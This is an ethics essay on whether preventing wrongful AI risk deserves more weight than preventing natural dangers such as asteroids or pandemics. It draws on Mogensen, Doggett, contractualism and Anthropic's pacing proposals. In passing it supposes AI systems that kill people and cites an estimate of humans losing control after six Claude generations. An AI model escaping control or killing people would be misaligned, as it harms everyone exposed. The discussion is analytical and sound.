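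Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, writes that Amodei wants the law to require companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases, and models could not go ahead if their safety and security had not kept up with their capabilities. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a separate framework, proposes a power to block or deter the *deployment* of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

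On the completed-wrong account, a regulator that blocks training prevents the whole wrong, because nobody faces any risk from that model. If it blocks only the release, the developer may already have wronged people by using the model internally and exposing them to an unjustified risk. On the harm-based account, blocking the release is the worse option only because it leaves some of the danger in place.

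A regulator is not a bystander, but an academic or donor who helps to get the law passed may be one. She should multiply the value of the law by the chance that her work causes it to pass. She should also consider what other companies would do. If blocking one company only led another to train an equally dangerous model, *q* would equal *p* and the formulas would give zero on every account. The blocked company would not have committed the wrong, but the people exposed would be no better off and would have the same complaint against the second company.

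Amodei's waiting period is harder to classify. Under his proposal, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, during which it may still use the model for safety and security work. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) argues that 14 days is far too short. Assuming six more generations of Claude before humans lose control, Häggström calculates that the waiting periods would delay the disaster by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

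If the average person has about 40 years left, as in Bostrom's model, an 84-day delay is about 0.6% of her remaining life. If the delay gains her those days only in the 2% of cases that end in catastrophe, it is worth about 0.02 × 0.006 ≈ 0.0001 of her remaining life, or roughly a hundredth of what she gains if somebody reduces the danger from 2% to 1%. On the completed-wrong account, a delay that only postpones the same risk prevents no wrong, because the developer imposes that risk later.

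So the waiting period is valuable mainly if people use the time to make the next model safer. For example, The Straits Times reports that in its other delay, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. We can't tell from the number of issues how much the risk of catastrophe fell, but unlike waiting alone, work like this can reduce the danger before the developer imposes it.

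### Research and vaccines

Outside researchers can do some of the same work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. Parekh adds that the pause is to last until the company improves its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. If an independent researcher published a better classifier during the pause and Anthropic adopted it, she would reduce the danger before release, but not the danger from earlier internal use.

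A safety researcher's work could fail to reduce risk if the developer responds by launching sooner. Suppose a company launches its models as soon as it can get the risk down to 1.5%. A new safety method then lets it launch earlier, but at the same 1.5% risk. People get the benefits of AI sooner, which may be worth having, but the researcher has not reduced the risk of the launch or prevented any wrong.

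Safety research can also change which risks a developer may impose. Contractualists compare a risk with the safer options available. A company might therefore be able to justify a risk of 1.2% when nobody knows how to lower it, but be unable to justify the same risk once a researcher has published a cheap way to halve it. If the company ignores the method, it wrongs everyone exposed to the risk, which it would not have done if the method had never been published.

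The wrong the company commits by refusing the bystander's help can't count against her, because the company could have used the method and chose not to. Taken literally, the completed-wrong formula would count it against her. So either a bystander shouldn't simply add up wrongs, or she shouldn't count those that other people commit by refusing her help.

Defences against engineered pandemics would normally be used after a developer has released a model that somebody misuses. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an Anthropic framework that includes investment in society's ability to withstand biological attacks and cyberattacks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses another developer's blueprint, which also includes a biodefence strategy. A vaccine that saves people after an attack prevents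 deaths on every account, and prevents wrongful deaths on the harm-based and mixed accounts. On the completed-wrong account, it comes too late to prevent the wrong of exposing them to the danger.

But a government might build these defences years before the release. If the developer knows that vaccines and protective equipment are ready, the risk it imposes, given the evidence, is lower from the start. That risk therefore depends on when the defences become available, not on when somebody uses them. If a government fills a stockpile in time, it can bring a release within the permitted limit even if nobody ever uses the supplies.

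In an engineered pandemic, someone other than the AI developer makes the pathogen. Suppose a terrorist gets help from an AI model, and a DNA manufacturer refuses the terrorist's suspicious order. By then the developer has exposed people to the danger of misuse, but the terrorist hasn't yet exposed them to the pathogen. On the completed-wrong account, the refusal can prevent the terrorist's wrong but not the developer's. A vaccine that the terrorist doesn't know about would save lives without preventing either wrong.

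The prospect of a lawsuit might make the developer more careful, though suing after people had died would not save them. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that AI companies should be liable for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that regulation is needed as well. A bystander who helps to preserve the right to sue might therefore make an engineered pandemic less likely.

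Many pandemic defences, unlike a rule about training, also work against natural dangers. An air filter removes a virus whether it came from a bat or a laboratory. Suppose a defence reduces each person's chance of dying in a natural pandemic by half a percentage point, and her chance of dying in an engineered one by the same amount. If the defence arrives after the developer has imposed its part of the danger, it is worth 0.0050 + 0.0055 = 0.0105 on the harm-based and mixed accounts, and 0.010 on the completed-wrong account. With weights like these, the bystander can install air filters without first working out where the next pandemic will come from.

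## Whether preventing a wrongful risk matters more than preventing a natural one

An air filter can protect against both wrongful and natural dangers, but most donors have to choose between them. A grant for research on controlling AI can't also pay for tracking asteroids, so the donor has to decide whether it matters that a danger is wrongful. In the calculations above, a wrongful death counted for a tenth more than a natural one, and a wrongful exposure to danger counted for 0.005 of a death. Those extra weights were only illustrations, and the right ones might be much larger, or zero.

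### Why the wrong might count

The philosopher Larry Temkin has claimed that wrongdoing makes an outcome worse, apart from any suffering it causes. Suppose two villages each lose ten people, one in a flood and the other to a gunman, and the deaths are equally painful. On Temkin's view, the shooting is the worse outcome, so anyone who could prevent only one of the two would have more reason to stop the gunman.

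Crisp and Pummer (2020), in *Effective Justice*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on claims about the value of outcomes. In their example, Donald is threatening to commit some small injustices and some larger ones. You can stop either group, with the same total benefit to people's welfare, and they think you have more reason to stop the larger ones. They argue that if justice gives you a reason to choose one of your own acts over another, it is hard to see why it should give you none when you can influence someone else's acts. They accept that this reason may be weaker, since a duty not to steal purses may be much stricter than any duty to stop purse thieves. But the example involves only injustices, so it doesn't show how to weigh an injustice against a misfortune.

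More direct evidence comes from wrongful acts that are *optimific*, meaning that their outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative. Lohmar (2025), in *Solving the Problem of Optimific Wrongs by Reinterpreting Non-Consequentialist Duties*, uses the familiar example of someone who kills one person to save five others with the victim's organs. Suppose a bystander could prevent the killing just by letting the killer see her. It seems that she should, although the five will then die. Frances Kamm has also reported the reaction that we ought to stop certain wrongs even when they would save more lives, and McMahan (2009) describes a related one in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*.

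In McMahan's case, a man's enemy is about to murder him. You can save him only by firing a gun that will break several of your bones, and McMahan assumes that this injury would excuse you from helping. You are unusually altruistic and would normally accept it, but you know that surgeons could use the man's organs to save several people. McMahan says most of us find it counterintuitive that you may let the enemy kill him for that reason.

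This is weaker evidence for giving weight to wrongs than it seems. If a tiger were about to kill the man, leaving him to die for the sake of his organs would seem almost as bad, even though a tiger does no wrong. People may be reacting to the plan to benefit from his death. McMahan himself seems not to give wrongs extra weight, since Crisp and Pummer list him, with T. M. Scanlon and Johann Frick, among the philosophers who have argued that we have no reason to prevent wrongdoing beyond our reason to prevent its bad effects.

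How much a bystander should care about someone else's wrong also depends on why it is wrong to kill one person to save five. Philosophers call a rule against such killing a *constraint*. If the constraint exists because each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, it forbids the killer to kill but gives the bystander no reason to intervene, since she complies with it either way.

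Suppose instead that the constraint is based on the victim's right not to be treated as a supply of organs. That right is at stake whoever the surgeon is, so a bystander who takes it seriously has some reason to protect the victim. A victim-based constraint therefore supports intervention more readily than an agent-based one. But the two can be hard to separate. McMahan discusses Warren Quinn's suggestion that people have stronger rights against intended harm than against merely foreseen harm, which would mean that the agent's state of mind affects how serious the victim's complaint is.

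Even a victim-based constraint doesn't settle whether preventing a wrongful risk matters more. The victim's right that the killer not cut him open is different from a right that passers-by stop the killer. In *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, Joe Carlsmith also objects that the distinction between doing and allowing harm doesn't matter in the right way to the people who might suffer the harm. The same worry arises about the distinction between wrongful and natural dangers. Someone in danger from both an AI developer and an asteroid would presumably want a bystander to work on whichever danger the bystander could reduce more.

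### The hiker and the trolley

Mogensen (2016), in *Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?*, argues that we may sometimes let other people commit wrongs that produce the best outcome. In Footbridge*, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. Someone is about to push a hiker off a bridge into its path, which would kill the hiker and stop the trolley, and you can prevent the push. In Tracks, there is no pusher, and the hiker is already on the line. The trolley will hit him and stop before it reaches the five unless you pull him to safety.

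The argument compares the two cases.

1. In Tracks, you need not pull the hiker to safety, because the five would then die.
2. In both cases, one person will die unless you intervene, and five will die if you do. The relevant difference is that in Footbridge*, the hiker's death would result from a wrongful act.
3. So you need not prevent the push either, unless the wrongfulness of an act is itself a reason to prevent it.

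Anyone who wants to resist this conclusion seems to need what Mogensen calls the *Wrong-Preventing Principle*, which holds that there is always some reason to prevent a wrong act beyond the reasons to prevent harm to its victim. Mogensen admits to being drawn to the view that you should stop the push, but raises three objections to the principle.

One objection is that the principle would leave people worse off for the sake of reducing wrongdoing. We can see how much worse by counting an ordinary death as 1 and letting the wrong add *k*. Stopping the push prevents one wrongful death and costs five lives, so it is justified only if

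1 + *k* > 5.

Preventing one wrongful killing therefore has to count more than five times as much as preventing an accidental death. With that weight, a donor would have to save one person from a murderer rather than five from malaria. This is very hard to accept, and the five would have good reason to object.

Mogensen also points out that, under the principle, it matters whether a human or a machine does the same thing. Suppose a malfunctioning robot is about to knock the hiker off the bridge. A robot that isn't a moral agent can't act wrongly, so the principle gives you no extra reason to stop it. You would have to save the hiker from a human pusher but could let the robot knock him off, although he would die in the same way and the same five people would live.

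The other difficulty is that wrongs can prevent other wrongs. Suppose a murderer set the trolley moving in order to kill the five. Pushing the hiker would still be wrong, but it would also prevent five murders. Five people die wrongfully if you stop the push, with a total badness of 5(1 + *k*), and one does if you don't, with a badness of 1 + *k*. However large *k* is, the principle now favours letting the push go ahead. But most people who thought you should stop the push in the original case would presumably still think so, so the principle doesn't seem to explain their reaction to that case either.

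### Two replies

In *Preventing Optimific Wrongings*, a reply to Mogensen, Sinclair (2016) suggests reasons to think that leaving the hiker on the line in Tracks would also be wrong. If so, step 1 fails, and so does the contrast between the two cases. Sinclair also argues that someone who accepts step 1 can coherently hold that you must prevent the push.

Sinclair agrees with Mogensen that it isn't generally wrong to fail to prevent wrongs that produce the best outcome. Nobody could prevent every injustice, and it would be strange to give priority to the ones that do the most good. But Sinclair thinks that in certain key cases you may not refrain from intervening *on the grounds that* the wrong will produce the best outcome. Whether you do wrong in those cases depends partly on why you stand aside. If you fail to stop the push because you are busy saving someone else, you haven't used the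 hiker's murder to rescue the five.

This distinction helps in choosing between dangers. A donor who spends her money on preventing asteroid impacts doesn't thereby endorse what an AI developer is doing. Someone who could easily stop a wrongful launch, but allows it because she wants the medical benefits, is much more like the person who leaves the hiker to the pusher. Sinclair's reply may count against the person who allows the launch, but it gives the donor no reason to switch from asteroids to AI.

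Lohmar rejects an extra duty to prevent immoral acts. Such a duty would presumably count in favour of killing one person to prevent several other killings, but non-consequentialists think we shouldn't break a duty ourselves to stop others from breaking it. Lohmar suggests that duties instead weaken the reasons in favour of the wrongful act. In the organ case, the duty not to kill would weaken the reason for the killing that the five patients' survival would otherwise provide. If it weakens that reason for the bystander as well as for the killer, she can stop the killing for the victim's sake without having to show that one life outweighs five.

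On Lohmar's proposal, wrongfulness adds nothing to a danger, so a bystander would have no more reason to prevent the developer's danger than an equal natural one. Wrongfulness could still matter when the wrongful act also does good. A launch, unlike an asteroid, might have benefits, and a bystander who could prevent it might not have to give them full weight. That would be hard on the 80-year-old whose life the launch might have extended, since she did nothing wrong and her reason to want a cure is just as strong.

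### How small a weight?

Mogensen's malaria objection counts only against giving wrongs a large extra weight. If the wrong in a murder counts as much as a tenth of a death, a donor should save one person from a murderer before saving one from malaria, but she should save two from malaria before saving one from a murderer. Few people would find that outrageous. The robot objection applies to any extra weight, but it also becomes less troubling as the weight shrinks, because the difference between human and machine then affects only close decisions.

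But a light weight, such as a tenth of a death, can't outweigh the four extra lives in Footbridge*, so someone who accepts the light version has to either say that you may let the push go ahead or explain the duty to stop it in some other way. The reaction that made the principle attractive supports only a heavy weight, which is implausible, so the light version needs different evidence.

*Letting Others Do Wrong* (Doggett 2020) adapts a case of McMahan's in which you can either stop a murderer from pushing ten people off a cliff or save ten others from a rockslide. Doggett thinks you should save one group and may save either, for the same reason in each case. If the rockslide threatened eleven people instead, many people would think you should save the eleven. But if each wrongful death counts as 1.1 natural deaths, the two groups are equal, and you may save the ten from the murderer.

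That counts against a weight as large as a tenth. We can repeat the test with 100 people about to be murdered and 101 in the way of the rockslide, and anyone who would insist on saving the 101 should give a wrong less than a hundredth of the weight of a death. Intuitions about these larger groups are less firm, though, and the method can't distinguish a very small weight from zero. Doggett's judgement that you may save either group of ten can't distinguish the two either, since a slight reason to prefer one group may be too weak to require you to save it.

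On Doggett's own view, the wrongness of an act matters little to what bystanders must do. According to this *Protection View*, letting someone do wrong is itself wrong only if the wrong has a victim and you owe that victim protection from it. Doggett lets his friend Bob tell his mother trivial lies, and thinks he owes her no protection from them. But he should stop someone from punching a mutual friend, even if the punch would hardly hurt, because he owes the friend protection. So how serious a wrong is doesn't directly determine whether a bystander must prevent it.

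This view is about duties, but a person can have a reason to do something without having a duty to do it. A donor choosing between two good projects may want to know which has slightly more in its favour, and a reason too weak to create a duty could still settle that. She usually isn't asking which project she would wrong people by neglecting.

In a footnote, Sinclair credits the philosopher Iason Gabriel with another possible ground for the principle. People who do wrong may harm themselves morally, so stopping them also benefits them. This would make the difference between human and robot less strange, because stopping a human pusher prevents somebody from becoming a killer, whereas a robot has no character to ruin. It also gives a bystander a reason to stop Shooter for Shooter's sake. But this benefit goes to the wrongdoer, and it would be odd to leave a stranger in danger mainly to give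 a reckless person, or a reckless company's executives, a clearer conscience.

### Stopping a shot or treating a stranger

The principle has much less support in cases of pure risk imposition, which lack the death that accompanies the wrong in Footbridge*.

Suppose the visitor in the doorway can knock the gun from Shooter's hand, or she can treat a stranger in the next room who has eaten a mushroom while foraging alone. The gun has a one in six chance of killing Target, and the mushroom has a one in six chance of killing the stranger. There is no time to do both, and Shooter will never play again whatever happens. On the completed-wrong account, stopping the shot prevents a wrong for certain as well as removing a one in six chance of death. Treating the stranger only removes the chance of death. (If natural risks are harms too, as some accounts imply, that harm is presumably on both sides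 and doesn't affect the choice.)

Many people would feel drawn to stop Shooter. Some of that feeling probably comes from facts about real gunmen that the case excludes, such as their tendency to endanger people again. The feeling is also stronger because the visitor can see Shooter doing something terrible, while the mushroom's effects are hidden.

The stranger could object that he shouldn't lose his chance of rescue just because his danger came from a fungus. If bystanders always gave priority to victims of wrongdoing, people in natural danger would never be chosen when the cases were otherwise equal. Tossing a coin would give him and Target an equal chance. Target could answer that she has more at stake, because she could lose her life and would also have somebody gamble with it for fun. That answer has some force, because people care how others treat them as well as whether they survive.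 It seems enough to make stopping Shooter permissible, but it isn't clear that it makes treating the stranger a mistake.

The answer is much less convincing if the mushroom is slightly more dangerous. Suppose it has a one in five chance of killing the stranger. Treating him would then prevent 0.2 expected deaths, while stopping the shot would prevent about 0.167. Anyone who thinks the visitor should treat him must value preventing the wrong less than preventing about 0.033 expected deaths.

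In a harder test, there is no danger at all. The visitor can see that the chamber is empty, but Shooter can't. If the risk depends on Shooter's evidence, Shooter is still about to wrong Target, as with the secretly replaced pills. The visitor can either prevent this wrong or save the mushroom-eater from an evening of stomach cramps. If Target will never learn what happened, it is at least reasonable to help the mushroom-eater first, because only the mushroom-eater will feel the difference.

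Harmless wrongs can still matter to bystanders. If you saw a man about to read his sister's diary, you would have some reason to distract him, even if she would never find out. But that reason is small, and if someone in the next room burned a hand, you would go and help them instead.

The scale of AI risk makes even a small reason hard to handle. A weight of 0.005 for each wrongful exposure sounds modest. But if a developer exposes eight billion people to an unjustified risk and the weights add up, the total comes to

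8,000,000,000 × 0.005 = 40 million deaths.

Suppose a bystander knows that a particular launch is safe, although the developer has good evidence that it isn't. She can either stop the launch or prevent a natural pandemic that will kill 30 million people. By the sum, she should stop the launch, which can't be right. So either the weight is far smaller than 0.005, or harmless wrongs to different people don't add up the way deaths do.

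It is hard to think of any number of harmless wrongs such that preventing them would justify leaving one child to die. So the Wrong-Preventing Principle seems weakest when applied to preventing pure risk impositions. A defender can still use the principle to break ties, and can say that each person has her own complaint without claiming that a bystander should add the complaints together.

### Who does the wrong when a machine kills?

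Mogensen's robot is no longer a far-fetched example. If only moral agents can do wrong, an AI system that killed people might have done no more wrong than a tiger that did the same.

In Doggett's example, a tiger is about to eat a man, Damon, and you can scare it off by raising the alarm. You should, even though the tiger does nothing wrong. But if somebody left the tiger's cage open, that person did wrong. Similarly, even if an AI system that endangers people does nothing wrong, its developer may have.

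Sinclair's notes cite both sides of a debate, mostly about autonomous weapons, over whether humans are always responsible for what autonomous machines do. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that they are, though they are not always to blame. Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow disagree. Matthias argues that if a machine learns to behave in ways nobody chose, there may be nobody responsible for the result. He calls this a *responsibility gap*.

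If Simpson and Müller are right, the difference between the human pusher and the robot is often smaller than Mogensen's objection suggests, because somebody built the robot or put it on the bridge. The difference remains only for a machine whose behaviour is nobody's responsibility. Such a machine is close to a natural danger, so it seems less odd to treat it like one.

A responsibility gap would affect the three accounts of risk differently. On the harm-based account, if nobody is responsible for the deaths a system causes, those deaths may wrong no one, in which case the bystander has no extra reason to prevent them. On the completed-wrong account, the gap makes no difference, because the developer still exposes people to the danger. The gap is also less plausible when the people building a system have publicly warned about its dangers. They may not foresee how a catastrophe would happen,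 but someone who leaves a tiger's cage open can be responsible for the resulting injuries without foreseeing which way the tiger will run.

A sufficiently advanced AI system might be a moral agent, able to understand what it was doing and to act wrongly. A catastrophe could then involve two wrongdoers, the system and its developer. If a bystander gave heavy weight to preventing wrongs, she would have to find out whether the system was a moral agent before deciding how urgently to protect people from it. That would be absurd, since the same people would die in either case. If she gave little weight to preventing wrongs, the answer would hardly affect her decision.

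The problem of wrongs that prevent other wrongs also arises for AI. Suppose a company's launch would be unjustified, but would lead two rivals to abandon equally unjustified launches. A bystander who only counted wrongs would let the company go ahead. Sinclair's reply suggests that the bystander should hesitate to allow the launch for that reason, though she might still allow it if that left everyone in much less danger. The company can't assume that the same calculation excuses its own launch, because a constraint may forbid doing something that others need not prevent.

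### Broken windows and unpaid debts

When it is too late to prevent a wrong, the victim still has a claim to repair, first against the wrongdoer. A bystander can't give Target the apology that Shooter owes her. If the danger continued, an AI developer would owe people an apology and would also have to remove the danger or pay for defences against it.

Crisp and Pummer think that promoting justice may involve rectifying past wrongs as well as preventing future ones. A bystander could therefore have a reason to see that the developer makes amends, but would have to weigh it against other people's needs.

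Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author consider this sort of competition in a post for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. In their case Window/Agony, Bill throws a rock through Ann's window out of pure malice. He can then either mend the window or save Carl, a stranger, from a slow and agonising death. Ann has a valid claim that Bill mend her window, but Fischer and the co-author think that Bill should save Carl and that it would be immoral for Ann to insist on the repair.

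They conclude that claims of justice don't automatically outrank claims based on need, so we have to compare how strong the claims are. Their more serious example is reparations for American slavery. The injustice was enormous, but they doubt that any living person's claim to reparations is clearly stronger than that of a child who will die of malaria without help.

The stakes in Window/Agony are very unequal, so the case doesn't show that justice has no weight. If Carl needed only a lift to the shops, Bill should presumably mend the window instead. Bill is also the one who broke it. If even he may leave Ann's window broken to save Carl, a passer-by who had no part in breaking it certainly may.

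The developer's duty to pay for safety can even give a bystander a reason to work on something else. Nobody caused the asteroid, so nobody owes its potential victims a defence on that ground, and they may depend entirely on governments and donors. The people a developer endangers can also turn to the developer, at least in principle. If a bystander can use lobbying or publicity to make the developer pay for its own safety research, she can spend her money on defence against the asteroid.

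In practice the developer may refuse. In *The nature and limits of the duty of rescue* (2020), the political philosopher David Miller says that when several people could help, he thinks justice requires each of them to do a fair share and no more. If some don't comply, the others have a reason, and sometimes a humanitarian duty, to do what those people left undone. Miller limits this duty of rescue to direct encounters between rescuer and victim, so it doesn't strictly cover a donor and the whole of humanity. But the idea extends naturally to that case, because the people at risk are in no less danger when somebody else should have protected them.

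### Malaria, pandemics and AI

Fischer and a co-author use contractualism to compare charities that protect people from malaria with work to prevent human extinction. They begin with Scanlon's view that you should interrupt a World Cup broadcast for ten minutes to free one technician from painful electric shocks, however many millions are watching, because the viewers' small objections can't be added together to outweigh the technician's.

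Fischer and a co-author then extend this reasoning to risks of death. Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. You can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would prevent two expected deaths, and helping Amy would prevent half of one. They think contractualism probably favours Amy, because her claim is fifty times as strong as anyone else's.

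Bednets resemble Amy's case, on their view, and preventing extinction resembles that of the 200. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of one in a million for an asteroid that causes extinction, and one in 30 for the largest man-made threat other than AI. They suppose that an effort to reduce such a threat might remove one ten-thousandth of it. For the one in 30 threat, each person's chance of death would then fall by

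1/30 × 1/10,000 = 1/300,000.

Suppose a bednet reduces a child's chance of dying by one in 1,000. Her claim to the net is 300 times as strong as anyone's claim to the other project. But if the project protects eight billion people, it prevents about 27,000 expected deaths, whereas 10,000 nets prevent ten. Some readers will take this difference as a reason to help the child, and others as a reason to reject the theory. Fischer and the co-author allow some adding up of claims that are close in strength, but they think claims this far apart shouldn't be weighed against each other.

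They concede that work on AI risk "clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism" if the probability of extinction is high enough and a donor can reduce it by enough. The danger would have to threaten people already alive, since any particular future person is very unlikely to exist. They also note that estimates of AI risk vary enormously, and doubt that most people hold views that would favor AI work.

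The case where a bystander can reduce the developer's risk from 2% to 1% easily meets their condition. Each person's chance of death falls by one in 100, ten times the reduction from the imaginary bednet. But hardly any donor can reduce the risk that much alone. If the risk is 10% and a donor's grant removes one ten-thousandth of it, each person's chance of death falls by one in 100,000. The bednet reduces the chance of death 100 times as much for the child who gets it.

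Wrongfulness has little effect on these rankings compared with the size of the danger and the donor's power to reduce it. For the grant to match the net, each wrongful death would have to count as much as 100 natural ones, which is twenty times the weight that Mogensen already found too heavy.

Malaria isn't a purely natural danger either. Mosquitoes don't wrong anyone, but Crisp and Pummer suggest that it may be unjust for so many people to be very badly off through no fault of their own, and they expect that helping the extremely poor will usually promote justice as well as welfare. A donor who gives AI risk extra weight because it is unjust should therefore ask whether the children who need bednets are also victims of injustice. If they are, both causes deserve extra weight, and it is no longer obvious which deserves more.

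Natural pandemics are a closer comparison with AI, because a severe one could also threaten nearly everyone alive. If a wrongful death counts for 10% more than a natural one, the extra weight changes a donor's choice only when the pandemic project would prevent more deaths than the AI project, but less than 10% more. Estimates of AI risk differ by much more than that. A donor who raises their estimate of the risk from 1% to 2% doubles the estimated value of a grant that removes a fixed share of it, an increase ten times as large as the one for wrongfulness.
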